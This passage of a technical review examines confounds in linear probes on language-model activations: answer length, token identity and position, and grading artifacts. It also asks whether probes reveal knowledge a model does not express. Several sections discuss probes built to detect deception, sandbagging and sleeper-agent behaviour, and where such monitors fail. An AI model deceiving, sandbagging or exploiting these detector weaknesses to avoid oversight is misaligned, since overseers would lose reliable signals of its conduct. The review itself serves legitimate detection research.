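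The term "live" is also misleading, because the labels in both corpora belong to answers that come with the dataset. None of the six models that wrote the RAGTruth responses is among the twelve that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested. A high score on RAGTruth shows that a model's activations differ between good and bad answers by other systems, but not that they can be used to detect the model's own mistakes.

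### Length in a model's own mistakes

Length is more than a minor problem because it affects models' own wrong answers as well as answers written to be wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that models' wrong answers tend to be longer than their right ones and vary more in length. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of questions, with a second language model grading the answers. It suggests that models elaborate to keep a false answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to more. The grading may also contribute, because it counted refusals as hallucinations, and a polite refusal is longer than a name or a date.

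The study then tried three detectors based only on length: the length of one answer, the average length of ten sampled answers, and how much those ten lengths varied. Averaged over the three question sets, with five example answers in the prompt, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
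| Variation in length | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model finds its own words) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy (how much the sampled answers differ in meaning) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore (how widely their activations scatter) | 0.747 | 0.694 |

On each model, one of the length detectors beats Eigenscore, which needs access to the activations, but none beats semantic entropy. Eigenscore correlates strongly with length (0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral), so it may largely be an indirect measure of length. The results show that a probe could use length, but not that trained probes do, because these detectors use no training labels.

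Length can also affect the labels, as it did when Kirin cut off long maths solutions. Many studies grade answers with ROUGE, which scores word overlap with a reference answer, and count any answer that scores below 0.3 as wrong. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral on one set of questions with ROUGE labels, compared with 0.584 when a language model graded the answers. Repeating the sentences of an answer four times, which adds no information, raised the measured AUROC on that set from 0.852 to 0.964.

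*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) describes the general mechanism. If the detector and the grader both penalise long answers, they agree more often than they should, and the detector gets credit for flagging correct answers that the grader marked wrong.

### Labelling agreement instead of correctness

One remedy is to change the labels so that the answer alone cannot predict them. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, do this in four steps:

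1. They sample up to 32 different answers to each question from the model.
2. A program grades each answer by comparing it with the reference.
3. They append either "True" or "False" to the answer.
4. The label is 1 if the appended word agrees with the grade and 0 if it doesn't.

This gives four classes of equal size:

| Model's answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| right | True | 1 |
| right | False | 0 |
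| wrong | True | 0 |
| wrong | False | 1 |

The first two rows contain the same answer with opposite labels, and so do the last two. Any score that depends only on the question and the answer, such as length, style or question difficulty, is therefore the same for both examples in a pair and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The appended word alone doesn't predict the label either, since "True" appears equally often with each label.

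A probe can still combine answer length with the word "True" or "False". Suppose 80% of short answers are right and 80% of long ones are wrong. A probe could predict agreement whenever a short answer comes with "True" or a long answer with "False". It would be correct 80% of the time with length as its only information about truth. A linear probe can't build this rule from separate signals for length and for the word, because it can only add them up. But small neural networks can, and Bhandari and colleagues use them as their main probes. They acknowledge this possibility and leave it for later work.

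Their linear probes may therefore be the better evidence, even though they score lower. On TriviaQA, which they used for training, the best linear probes reached 0.711, 0.610 and 0.632 on the three models, compared with 0.759, 0.687 and 0.732 for the networks. A linear probe can score above chance only if the language model has already combined the appended word with something about the answer. That could be correctness, though in principle it could also be a cue such as length.

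Bhandari and colleagues compared the scheme with ordinary right/wrong labels, using the same kind of network trained on TriviaQA. The AUROCs below are for new TriviaQA questions and for two datasets that the probes had not seen:

| Model | Test set | Four-class labels | Right/wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | TriviaQA | 0.759 | **0.769** |
| | HaluEval | **0.745** | 0.654 |
| | PopQA | **0.653** | 0.541 |
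| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.687 | **0.752** |
| | HaluEval | **0.710** | 0.694 |
| | PopQA | **0.678** | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | **0.732** | 0.615 |
| | HaluEval | **0.678** | 0.607 |
| | PopQA | 0.573 | **0.585** |

Probes trained on right/wrong labels perform better on TriviaQA, the training dataset, for two of the three models, but probes trained on the new labels perform better in five of the six transfers. This is what you would expect if right/wrong labels let a probe learn cues that work only on TriviaQA. The pattern is clearest for Gemma. For Llama on HaluEval, the difference is less than 0.02. For Qwen, the right/wrong probe was already worse on TriviaQA, so its poor transfer may have a different cause.

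The comparison also changed the token position along with the labels. The four-class probes read the activation at the appended word, while the ordinary probes read it at the last token of the answer. The appended word may prompt the model to evaluate the answer, in which case ordinary labels might work just as well at that position. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. Training a right/wrong probe on the appended word would test this explanation.

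A smaller problem is that the two kinds of probe did not always have matching test sets. For Llama on PopQA, the four-class set had 1,420 examples and the ordinary set had 2,883, although the four-class set should be twice as large as the ordinary one if both come from the same answers. Another is that the grading program marked requests for clarification as wrong answers. These requests made up 21.7% of Llama's responses on PopQA but only about 1% on TriviaQA, so part of the PopQA test used a kind of response that was rare in the probes' training data.

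The HaluEval scores lie between 0.61 and 0.75 for every set of labels, far below 0.997. In this test, the models got only the question and wrote their own answers, which removed both ChatGPT's long made-up answers and the knowledge passage.

### When length explains little

Rathmayr and colleagues built their RAGTruth probe to detect responses that go beyond the retrieved passages they are supposed to rely on. A separate model, the observer, reads the passages, the question and the finished response. The probe is a logistic regression on the observer's activations, averaged over the response tokens at a middle layer.

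On 2,700 test responses from RAGTruth, length alone predicted whether a response was supported with an AUROC of 0.664, so it was a confound. To check whether their best probe depended on length, Rathmayr and colleagues divided the responses into ten groups by length and compared supported and unsupported responses only within each group. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, a loss of about 3% of its advantage over chance.

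RAGTruth's construction probably helps, because the same six models wrote both the supported and the unsupported responses, and nobody asked them to hallucinate. Which model wrote a response still matters somewhat, since the share of responses with unsupported content ranges from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B. Scoring each model's responses separately and averaging the results gives 0.857, a larger drop than the one for length.

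The probe also worked on HaluEval's question-answering items without retraining, with AUROCs from 0.837 to 0.943 across four observers. Rathmayr and colleagues take this as evidence that it detects more than the habits of RAGTruth's annotators, but the two datasets share a length pattern that weakens this evidence. Longer question-answering responses in RAGTruth are more often unsupported (length alone reaches an AUROC of 0.712), and the pattern is more extreme in HaluEval. Rathmayr and colleagues ran their length check only on RAGTruth.

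Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, also found that length had little effect, this time with supplied answers. Their logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.952 over three models and three datasets, while length alone reached at most 0.610 on any dataset. Removing the part of the signal that length could predict changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003. They used HaluEval's dialogues, not its question-answering items, so their result doesn't conflict with the large length difference in *Chainpoll*.

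A small follow-up experiment shows why such a check is not enough. Lee and colleagues fitted a difference-of-means probe to the supplied right and wrong answers, then used it to score answers that Qwen2.5-7B had written itself to 817 TruthfulQA questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.477, about chance. The direction that separated the model's own right and wrong answers was almost perpendicular to the one from the supplied pairs. Lee and colleagues conclude that their findings apply only to supplied pairs. Something other than length distinguished the supplied right answers from the wrong ones, but it did not help detect the model's own mistakes.

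## Which token is read, and where it stands

Two answers can match in length and style but differ in the token at which the probe reads them. The activation there depends on the token and its position in the text, so if either correlates with the label, the probe can use it as a shortcut.

### What an activation reveals about its token

The running total behind each activation starts from the token's embedding, a fixed vector that stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it. GPT-2 and some other older models add a position vector to the embedding, while most newer models account for position when attention brings in information from earlier tokens.

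In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models to identify a word's base form from its activation, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, linear probes were 80% to 100% accurate in the early layers and less accurate in later ones, though accuracy fell less in the larger text-generating models. When Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label, the probes learned these labels about as well as the real ones. A probe can therefore learn almost any label, even a random one, that depends only on which word it reads.

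Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used linear probes for the harder task of recovering the exact token from the model's whole vocabulary. Accuracy was very high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle. It partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the last ones.

Many researchers read the middle layers, where token identity is hardest to recover, but this doesn't remove the problem. Finding the right token among a hundred thousand or more is much harder than telling "Yes" from "No", so a probe that fails at the first task may still do the second easily at the same layer. Rizwan and colleagues also compared the activations for a sentence with those for a paraphrase and for a sentence that shared most of its words but meant something else. The sentence with the different meaning was closer more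 often in the middle layers than in any others.

### Different tokens for the two classes

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on a dataset where every true answer is "Yes" and every false answer is "No". If she reads the activation at the answer token, the probe can reach an AUROC of 1 from the embedding alone, before the model has processed the question. Testing the probe on new questions built the same way would give the same score.

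A partial imbalance also helps the probe. If 70% of the true answers and 30% of the false ones are "Yes", a score that depends only on the token ranks the true answer higher in 49% of true-false pairs and ties in 42%, for an AUROC of 0.70. The same happens with the option letters "A" and "B" if one of them is correct more often.

Position can leak the label in the same way. If honest replies are one sentence long and deceptive replies are a long paragraph, a probe that reads the last token can tell them apart by that token's position, even if every reply ends in a full stop.

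One can check for the token leak with little compute by training the same probe on the embeddings. They contain nothing about the context, so if the probe succeeds, it must be using the tokens themselves. If it fails, there may still be a leak, because later layers may combine the token with its position or with the question.

### Subtracting "No" from "Yes"

In a yes/no contrast pair, the two classes always have different tokens. The researcher gives the model a question such as "Are you being deceptive?", writes "Yes" as its reply and stores the activation at that token. She does the same with "No" and subtracts:

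h(Yes) − h(No) = T + M

Here T is the difference due to the tokens themselves, and M is the difference due to what they mean as answers to this question. The researcher wants to measure M, but one pair gives only the sum of T and M, which is not enough to separate them. This is a simplification, because real layers mix the two.

An invented example shows how T can reverse a probe. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for how much the text resembles "Yes" rather than "No", and one for deception. "Yes" is at (4, 1) and "No" is at (−4, −1), so the probe's direction, "Yes" minus "No", is (8, 2). A deceptive reply full of denials at (−1, 1) scores −8 + 2 = −6, and an honest reply at (1, −1) scores 8 − 2 = 6, so the probe ranks the honest reply as more deceptive. Flipping the sign would rank this pair correctly, but the probe would mostly be detecting denials.

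In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a team at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, fitted a probe to this single question, and it worked poorly. According to von Klinski and colleagues, this probe's direction was also the reverse of what one would expect, and the team had chosen it on the basis of empirical results.

The reversed sign did not work everywhere either. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the probe on Llama 3.3 70B, using true answers from the ordinary assistant and false ones from personas such as a flat-earther. Its AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones was only 0.196. Flipping the sign back would raise this to 0.804, but would lower the AUROC from 0.956 to 0.044 on another test, in which the wrong answers follow a formatting instruction and the right ones break it.

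Token identity could explain the reversal, but these results do not establish that it does. The meaning of the answers could also be responsible, since "Yes" is a candid admission and "No" is what a liar would answer.

The other yes/no probe that von Klinski and colleagues tested, built from "Are you a helpful AI?", gives a further clue. On three of their five tests, the AUROCs of the two probes add up to almost exactly 1:

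| Test | "Are you a helpful AI?" | "Are you being deceptive?" |
|---|---|---|
| Persona answers, each under its own prompt | 0.549 | 0.196 |
| Persona answers, all under the persona's prompt | 0.325 | 0.655 |
| False answer more likely than the true one | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| Persona holds a false belief | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| False answer follows the formatting instruction | 0.046 | 0.956 |

Two probes that rank examples in opposite orders would produce such sums. A shared token component could explain this pattern if "yes" was the truthful end of one direction and the deceptive end of the other. If "yes" was the truthful end of both, the pattern is evidence against token identity as the explanation, because the shared component should have made the probes agree. Either way, the other two tests do not fit a simple reversal.

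Anthropic has stronger evidence that meaning can affect a probe's ranking more than the token does. Its one-pair probes for sleeper agents (models trained to misbehave on a trigger) worked both when the direction was "no" minus "yes" after "Are you a helpful AI?" and when it was "yes" minus "no" after "Are you doing something dangerous?". T has opposite signs in these two directions, so if it had determined the ranking, one of the probes would have ranked the prompts backwards. Questions with no clear answer generally gave much worse probes, some of which would have worked better with their direction reversed.

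Adding more pairs removes T only if "Yes" is the positive answer in some pairs and the negative answer in others. For "Are you being deceptive?", subtracting "No" from "Yes" gives T + M. For "Are you being honest?", subtracting "Yes" from "No" gives roughly −T + M, so the average of the two is M.

### A reasoning signal that survived position controls

Position is a problem even when every example comes from the same kind of text. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) studied this in chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They ran a model twice on each GSM8K problem, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with an instruction to answer directly. They then used activation patching, which meant replacing the activation at the last token of the direct prompt with one from the same layer in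 the reasoning, and let the model continue.

Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without it. A patch from the first quarter of the reasoning led to the right answer 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter. Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar decline, from 36.0% to 23.2%.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, labeled an activation "recovering" if patching it into the direct prompt gave the right answer, and "failed" otherwise. Across 25 tasks, they trained linear probes to predict this label and tested them on held-out questions. Because early activations succeed more often, a probe could do well by estimating how far into the reasoning a token comes.

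They built two controls to measure this. Suppose patching succeeds at token 12 in three of ten chains. The origin control gives all ten token-12 activations the same random label, so a probe can predict the label only by recognising where the activation came from. The within-position control shuffles the three success labels and seven failure labels among the ten activations. A probe trained on these labels can learn that position 12 has a 30% success rate, but not which of its activations succeed.

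Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes in the same way as the real ones and subtracted their AUROCs. They call the difference selectivity. The averages over the 25 tasks were:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the real probe | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC of the origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUROC of the within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against the origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
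| Selectivity against the within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that these late-layer activations carry information about position. But position alone explains little of the probes' success, because the actual success rates differ too little between positions. The within-position control shows this, since selectivity against it was positive for all 50 probes, although the lowest value, for Qwen on causal judgement, was only 0.042.

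Token type could also explain part of a probe's performance. In the GSM8K study, patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time on Llama, compared with 13.2% for patches from operands (the numbers that go into a calculation). Token 12 may be a verb in one chain and an operand in another, and neither control removes that difference. Question difficulty is another possible explanation. The within-position control randomizes which questions succeed, so a real probe that detects easy questions would beat it.

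An intervention by Mehrafarin and Konstas rules out question difficulty as the whole explanation. For each question, they averaged the recovering activations from its chain and rotated the direct prompt's activation to match the average's direction. This raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 80%. Using the average of the failed activations from the same chain lowered it to 9%. The two kinds of activation therefore differ within a question, and the difference affects the answer. The two averages could still come from different types of token, and sorting the activations required knowing the right answer.

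### Choosing where to read

Probes often read the last token of a response, but that token varies between responses. It may be a full stop, the answer itself if the response is one word long, or an arbitrary word if the response hit the token limit.

Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, read the exact answer token instead. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city", this is the token for "Canberra", or the last of its tokens if the name is split into several. They found that a model's errors were easier to detect there than at the end of the response. But right and wrong answers are different words, so the probe could learn from the words themselves, for example that famous names are more often right. The answer's position also varies with how much the model writes before it.

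Reading the same token in every example avoids direct differences in that token's embedding. Von Klinski and colleagues read the marker that ends the model's turn. Their results from two probes trained on the same factual statements suggest that this may help. The probe that read the last token of a bare statement scored 0.628 on the persona answers, while the probe that read the end-of-turn marker scored 0.899. However, the second probe's statements were also in a chat format, so the change of token may not be the reason for the higher score. Attention can still carry the identity of earlier tokens to the marker, including a "Yes" or "No" just before it.

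Averaging over the response reduces the influence of any one token, but it brings in the whole vocabulary of the response. The average activation includes the average embedding:

average embedding = Σ (share of tokens that are word v) × embedding(v)

Averaging activations across tokens works like a rough word count, so a probe trained on the averages can pick up hedging, formatting tags or anything else that is more frequent in one class. Rizwan and colleagues found that averages were generally better than the last token for telling a paraphrase from a sentence with similar words. But Apollo Research found cases where a probe's average score was wrong even though its scores on the individual tokens looked reasonable.

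A 2026 experiment shows how much the choice can matter. A researcher trained probes on role-play dialogues and tested them on sandbagging, which means deliberately answering worse than one can. The test used 912 supplied multiple-choice responses, with activations from Llama-3.2-3B. One probe averaged the whole response and the other its last four tokens. The researcher also replaced each response with a fixed sentence that stated only the chosen answer. The AUROCs were:

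| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

On the same original responses, one probe ranked honest and deceptive answers mostly backwards and the other did slightly better than chance. The fixed sentence raised one score by 0.207 and lowered the other by 0.192. These changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448).

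The experiment is good evidence that a deception result can depend on the averaging rule, but not that formatting caused the reversal. Each averaging rule had its own fitted probe, so the direction changed along with the tokens. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that had justified the sandbagging labels. The question collection alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946, and the question was still in the context when the model processed the fixed sentence.

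### Keeping the token and position from predicting the label

The simplest remedy is to append the same text to every example and read the activations on that text. Apollo Research added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No" to each conversation. A probe trained on these activations separated deceptive responses almost perfectly from control responses. The appended text cannot explain this, because it was the same in both classes, but the topic might, since the control responses had nothing to do with deception.

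*Telling FIBS* appends a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to honest and deceptive replies, and follows each kind of reply with "Yes" in some examples and "No" in others. As in the four-class scheme of Bhandari and colleagues, the answer alone does not reveal the label.

When they test a probe, they often score both answers to the same conversation and take the difference. Suppose the score is a sum of c, which depends on the conversation, t, which depends on the answer token, and m, which depends on whether the answer is a lie in that conversation:

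score(Yes) − score(No) = (t_yes − t_no) + (m_yes − m_no)

The conversation's contribution, c, cancels. The token term is the same for every conversation, so it cannot change the ranking or the AUROC. The cancellation is only approximate for probes that combine these contributions in more complicated ways, including the larger probes in *Telling FIBS*.

If the answers are option letters, a researcher can randomise what the letters mean for each example, so that "A" means "true" in one prompt and "false" in another. The letter alone then predicts the label no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). Randomisation also works when the probe reads the token just before the answer, where it could otherwise succeed by predicting which letter the model is about to write. A probe can still combine the letter with its meaning in the prompt to work out which answer the model chose, so randomisation does not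 separate the model's choice from its belief.

To control for position, she can restrict the comparison to positive and negative examples from the same token number, much as the within-question comparison uses only answers to the same question. Where she starts counting matters, because token 90 may be near the end of one response and in the middle of another. Matching on the distance from the end as well would fix this, but would restrict the comparison to responses of equal length.

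## Does a probe find knowledge that the model does not express?

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer while a probe on its activations picks out the right one. Many researchers take this as evidence that language models know more than they say. The claim compares the probe's score with the model's own output, which researchers can measure in several ways. They can use the answer the model writes or the probability it gives each possible answer. They can also show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the scores of "yes" and "no". A probe that is more accurate than the written answer may not be more accurate than the other two measures.

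*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of probes with models' direct answers, using two older models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, a probe on GPT-J was right 71.0% of the time and the model's direct answers 50.4%. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the two were less than a point apart. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare, except on CREAK. Unlike the models, the probes had been trained on labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled examples, its direct answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on one dataset and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

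### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the claim a precise definition. For one question, take every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model's knowledge K, under some way of scoring answers, is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K is the within-question AUROC, except that a tie counts as zero instead of a half. An internal score may use activations, and an external score may use only the probabilities of output tokens. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score.

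They tested three external scores: the model's probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). For P(True), they showed the model an answer, asked it to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, and took the probability of "A".

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The two correct and four incorrect candidate answers form eight pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. On Gemma 2 9B, the probability of writing the answer ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five and the probe ranked all eight. One of the three pairs that P(True) did not rank correctly was a tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group".

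The test used about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and used a language model to grade them. They added the reference answer if it was not among the samples.

The probe is a logistic regression on the activations for a question and a candidate answer. Its training set had 2,000 other questions, 500 from each relation, all of which the model answered correctly when it always chose its most probable next token. That answer was the positive example. For the negative example, the researchers sampled answers to the same question at a high temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, until they got a wrong one. Because each question has both a correct and a wrong answer, the probe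 can't score well just by recognising familiar questions.

The probe beat every external score on all three models and all four relations. Its average K was 40% higher (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50) than that of the best external score, which was always P(True). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

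The practical gain was smaller. Returning the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while returning the most probable one raised it to 22.3%.

### What the answers themselves could give away

The identity of the answer can raise K, although question difficulty cannot. Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that also appeared in the test set, and questions whose text contained the answer. For questions about spouses, they also made sure that nobody asked about in training was an answer in the test set, and that nobody asked about in the test set was an answer in training. The probe therefore can't have learned the answer to a test question from a training question about the other spouse.

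The same answer can still recur after all of these filters, because a record label has many artists and a manufacturer has many products. If Columbia is often the right answer in training and obscure labels are often wrong, the probe can favour Columbia on new questions without any knowledge of the artist. Giving a probe the answer without the question would measure how much this contributes to the gap. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, which was also significant for spouses, whose names seldom recur.

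The probe may also have used the form of the answer as a shortcut. The positive examples all matched the wording of the reference answer, while the negatives came from more random sampling. Matching the reference finds only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation. On 64% of the test questions, the model never produced the reference wording and the researchers added it themselves. A probe that had learned to favour standard names would rank these added answers highly, which could account for some of the 9%.

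### A model that always answers YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B answer in one word whether a conclusion follows from the premises of a logic problem. They wrote 600 problems by applying each of 30 proof structures to 20 topics. Each problem appears once with its valid conclusion and once with a foil, a version made invalid by a single edit.

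The model answered YES to all 1,200 trials, so it was right exactly half the time. A linear probe on the activation at the answer token had an AUROC of 0.964 (95% interval 0.950 to 0.976) on proof structures it had not trained on. The answer token was always YES, so the probe cannot have used its identity.

The probe's result looks like a clear case of hidden knowledge only if we compare it with the model's written answers and ignore the rest of its output. The output also includes the logit margin, here the score for YES minus the score for NO. A model that has to choose between the two words answers YES whenever this margin is above zero. With no probe and no training, the margin had an AUROC of 0.887, which gives it about five-sixths of the probe's advantage over chance.

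A model can rank valid conclusions above invalid ones and still answer YES every time. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 3.5 and 3.1, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.7 and 2.3. The model answers YES to all four because every margin is above zero. With a threshold of 2.9, all four answers would be right. Moving the threshold doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same.

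The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold of about 2.93 on 29 proof structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well, and it requires no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

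Putting four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and accuracy rose to 81.4%, while the margin's AUROC hardly changed (0.880 to 0.893). When the model could reason at length before answering, it was right 90.2% of the time, about as often as the probe (89.8%).

The offset depends heavily on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). A threshold fitted for one wording worked less well for another.

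Using letters as answers caused a failure that changing the threshold can't fix. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to reply "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one option order, which means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. P(True) in *Inside-Out* also used the letters A and B. The letters may have weakened P(True), but they can't have reversed it, because it was the best external score.

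In larger models, the margin performs almost as well as the probe. Its AUROC was 0.979 at 4 billion parameters and 0.980 at 8 billion, compared with 0.989 for both probes. But the 8-billion-parameter model's written answers were right only 84.8% of the time, mainly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO.

### Identical words, and a maze

The probe's score of 0.964 doesn't come entirely from checking the logic. In 527 of the 600 foils, the edit reversed the conclusion, for example by adding "not", which may simply make it sound less plausible. A probe on activations for the conclusion alone still reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. On negated conclusions, it reached 0.933 without the premises. Plausibility could help the margin in the same way.

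Foils made of the same words as the valid conclusion are a harder test. For example, one foil swaps "application" and "module" in a sentence about which one builds and which one passes its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.897 on 73 such foils. On those that swap the roles of two things, it was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The sample is small, but the probe does detect something about whether a conclusion follows from the premises.

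The maze task removes plausibility altogether. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the candidate answer gives its final position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps. A probe given only the candidate scored exactly 0.500. The 0.6-billion-parameter model again answered YES every time:

| Task | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
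| Logic | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Maze, 2–3 steps | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Maze, 4–6 steps | 0.538 | 0.581 |

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. The short mazes don't fit this conclusion well, because the margin beats chance there by less than half as much as the probe does. Even this task may contain a small cue, because the right endpoint can repeat numbers from the moves. For example, after "3 left, 2 up", the ant is at (−3, 2).

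### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, the margin and the probe together suggest why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Case | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | a new threshold |
| Concealed | about 0.5 | high | access to the activations |
| Absent | low | low | neither |

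Miscalibration explains most of the logic result, leaving 0.076 (interval 0.057 to 0.096) as concealed knowledge. The long mazes are close to a case of absent knowledge, and the short mazes are a weak case of concealment.

A shortcut can also make a probe outperform the model's own answers, so a probe's lead may not show that the model conceals knowledge. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested this in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* on larger models, which judged whether their own programs were correct. On Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe had an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.759 for the model's probability of "Yes". When the probe had trained on a different programming language, its AUROC fell to 0.790, against 0.755 for the probability of "Yes". On gpt-oss-20b, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.693, while that of the probability of "Yes" went from 0.696 to 0.691.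 Neither of the remaining leads was statistically significant. Much of the apparent concealment was specific to the language of the training programs, though three other methods that read activations kept a lead of about 0.05 on Qwen.

When a linear probe does not find the answer, this shows only that the probe could not read it from one layer at one token. A more complex probe might find it.

Some recent claims of hidden knowledge lack a comparison between the probe and the model's own margin on the same question. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) put errors into the earlier steps of arithmetic problems. Their probes detected these errors with AUROCs above 0.98 but were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. The researchers compared detection with general measures of uncertainty, such as how widely the model spreads its probability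 over possible next words. A closer comparison would be the margin between "yes" and "no" when the model is asked whether the earlier step is correct.

### When the model writes its own answers

Villuri and colleagues adopted the YES/NO design after an audit of the more usual one, in which the model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is right. They had models write the conclusions to the logic problems themselves. As a text-only baseline, they used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. The AUROCs below are for transfer:

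| Grading | Ten text features | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Two language models, strict (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Two language models, lenient (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Adding the activations to the text features did not improve the results. Most of the models' failures were fragments or incomplete conclusions, which a reader can see without a probe. For predictions made before the answer began, four features of the problem's difficulty transferred better than every probe.

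The keyword grader counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference. As with ROUGE, the label then partly measures length and wording, so a probe that detects these appears to detect correctness, even on new problems labelled by the same grader. When the two language models graded strictly, the share of answers marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. The probe and the text features were almost level under keyword grading, but the text features led by 0.13 under strict grading.

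Kirin found a similar pattern when using a probe to choose among four finished answers to each logic question. The probe chose a correct answer for 34 of 39 questions. A selector that used only surface features, such as length and whether there was a line with the final answer, chose correctly for 35. When Kirin resampled until every answer was readable, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions and the selector on 24, which is weak evidence that the probe is better.

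The activations may still contain information about correctness, but this design can't establish that when the visible answer predicts the label equally well. The models were also small and often failed to write a complete answer, whereas a stronger model's mistakes may be much harder to see.

### From logic problems to facts

Logic problems are a poor place to look for hidden knowledge because the prompt contains everything needed to solve them, whereas answering a factual question depends on what the model remembers. *Masked by Consensus* supports this distinction. It examined questions that one model got right and another got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than the other model's activations did, by about 5%, but they had no such advantage on mathematical questions.

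The threshold offset can't explain the result of *Inside-Out* either. K depends only on how a score ranks the answers to one question, so an offset doesn't affect it. The offset matters for studies that compare a probe's accuracy with the model's. It could have contributed to the 50.4% on CREAK.

The need to compare a probe with the model's own judgement of the same answer does carry over. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) made this comparison for medical exam questions in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measuring the model's judgement by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Their probe was ahead by 0.05 AUROC on a model with 2 billion parameters and by 0.04 on one with 4 billion. It was within 0.01 on Qwen2.5-7B and tied on Llama-3-8B, even though they chose the probe's best layer using the test results. Llama-3-8B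 is also the model with the 14% gap in *Inside-Out*. The wrong answers in *Inside-Out* were the model's own and the facts were more obscure, which may make the model's stated judgement less reliable. It may also matter that *Inside-Out* used the letter "A" instead of "Yes".

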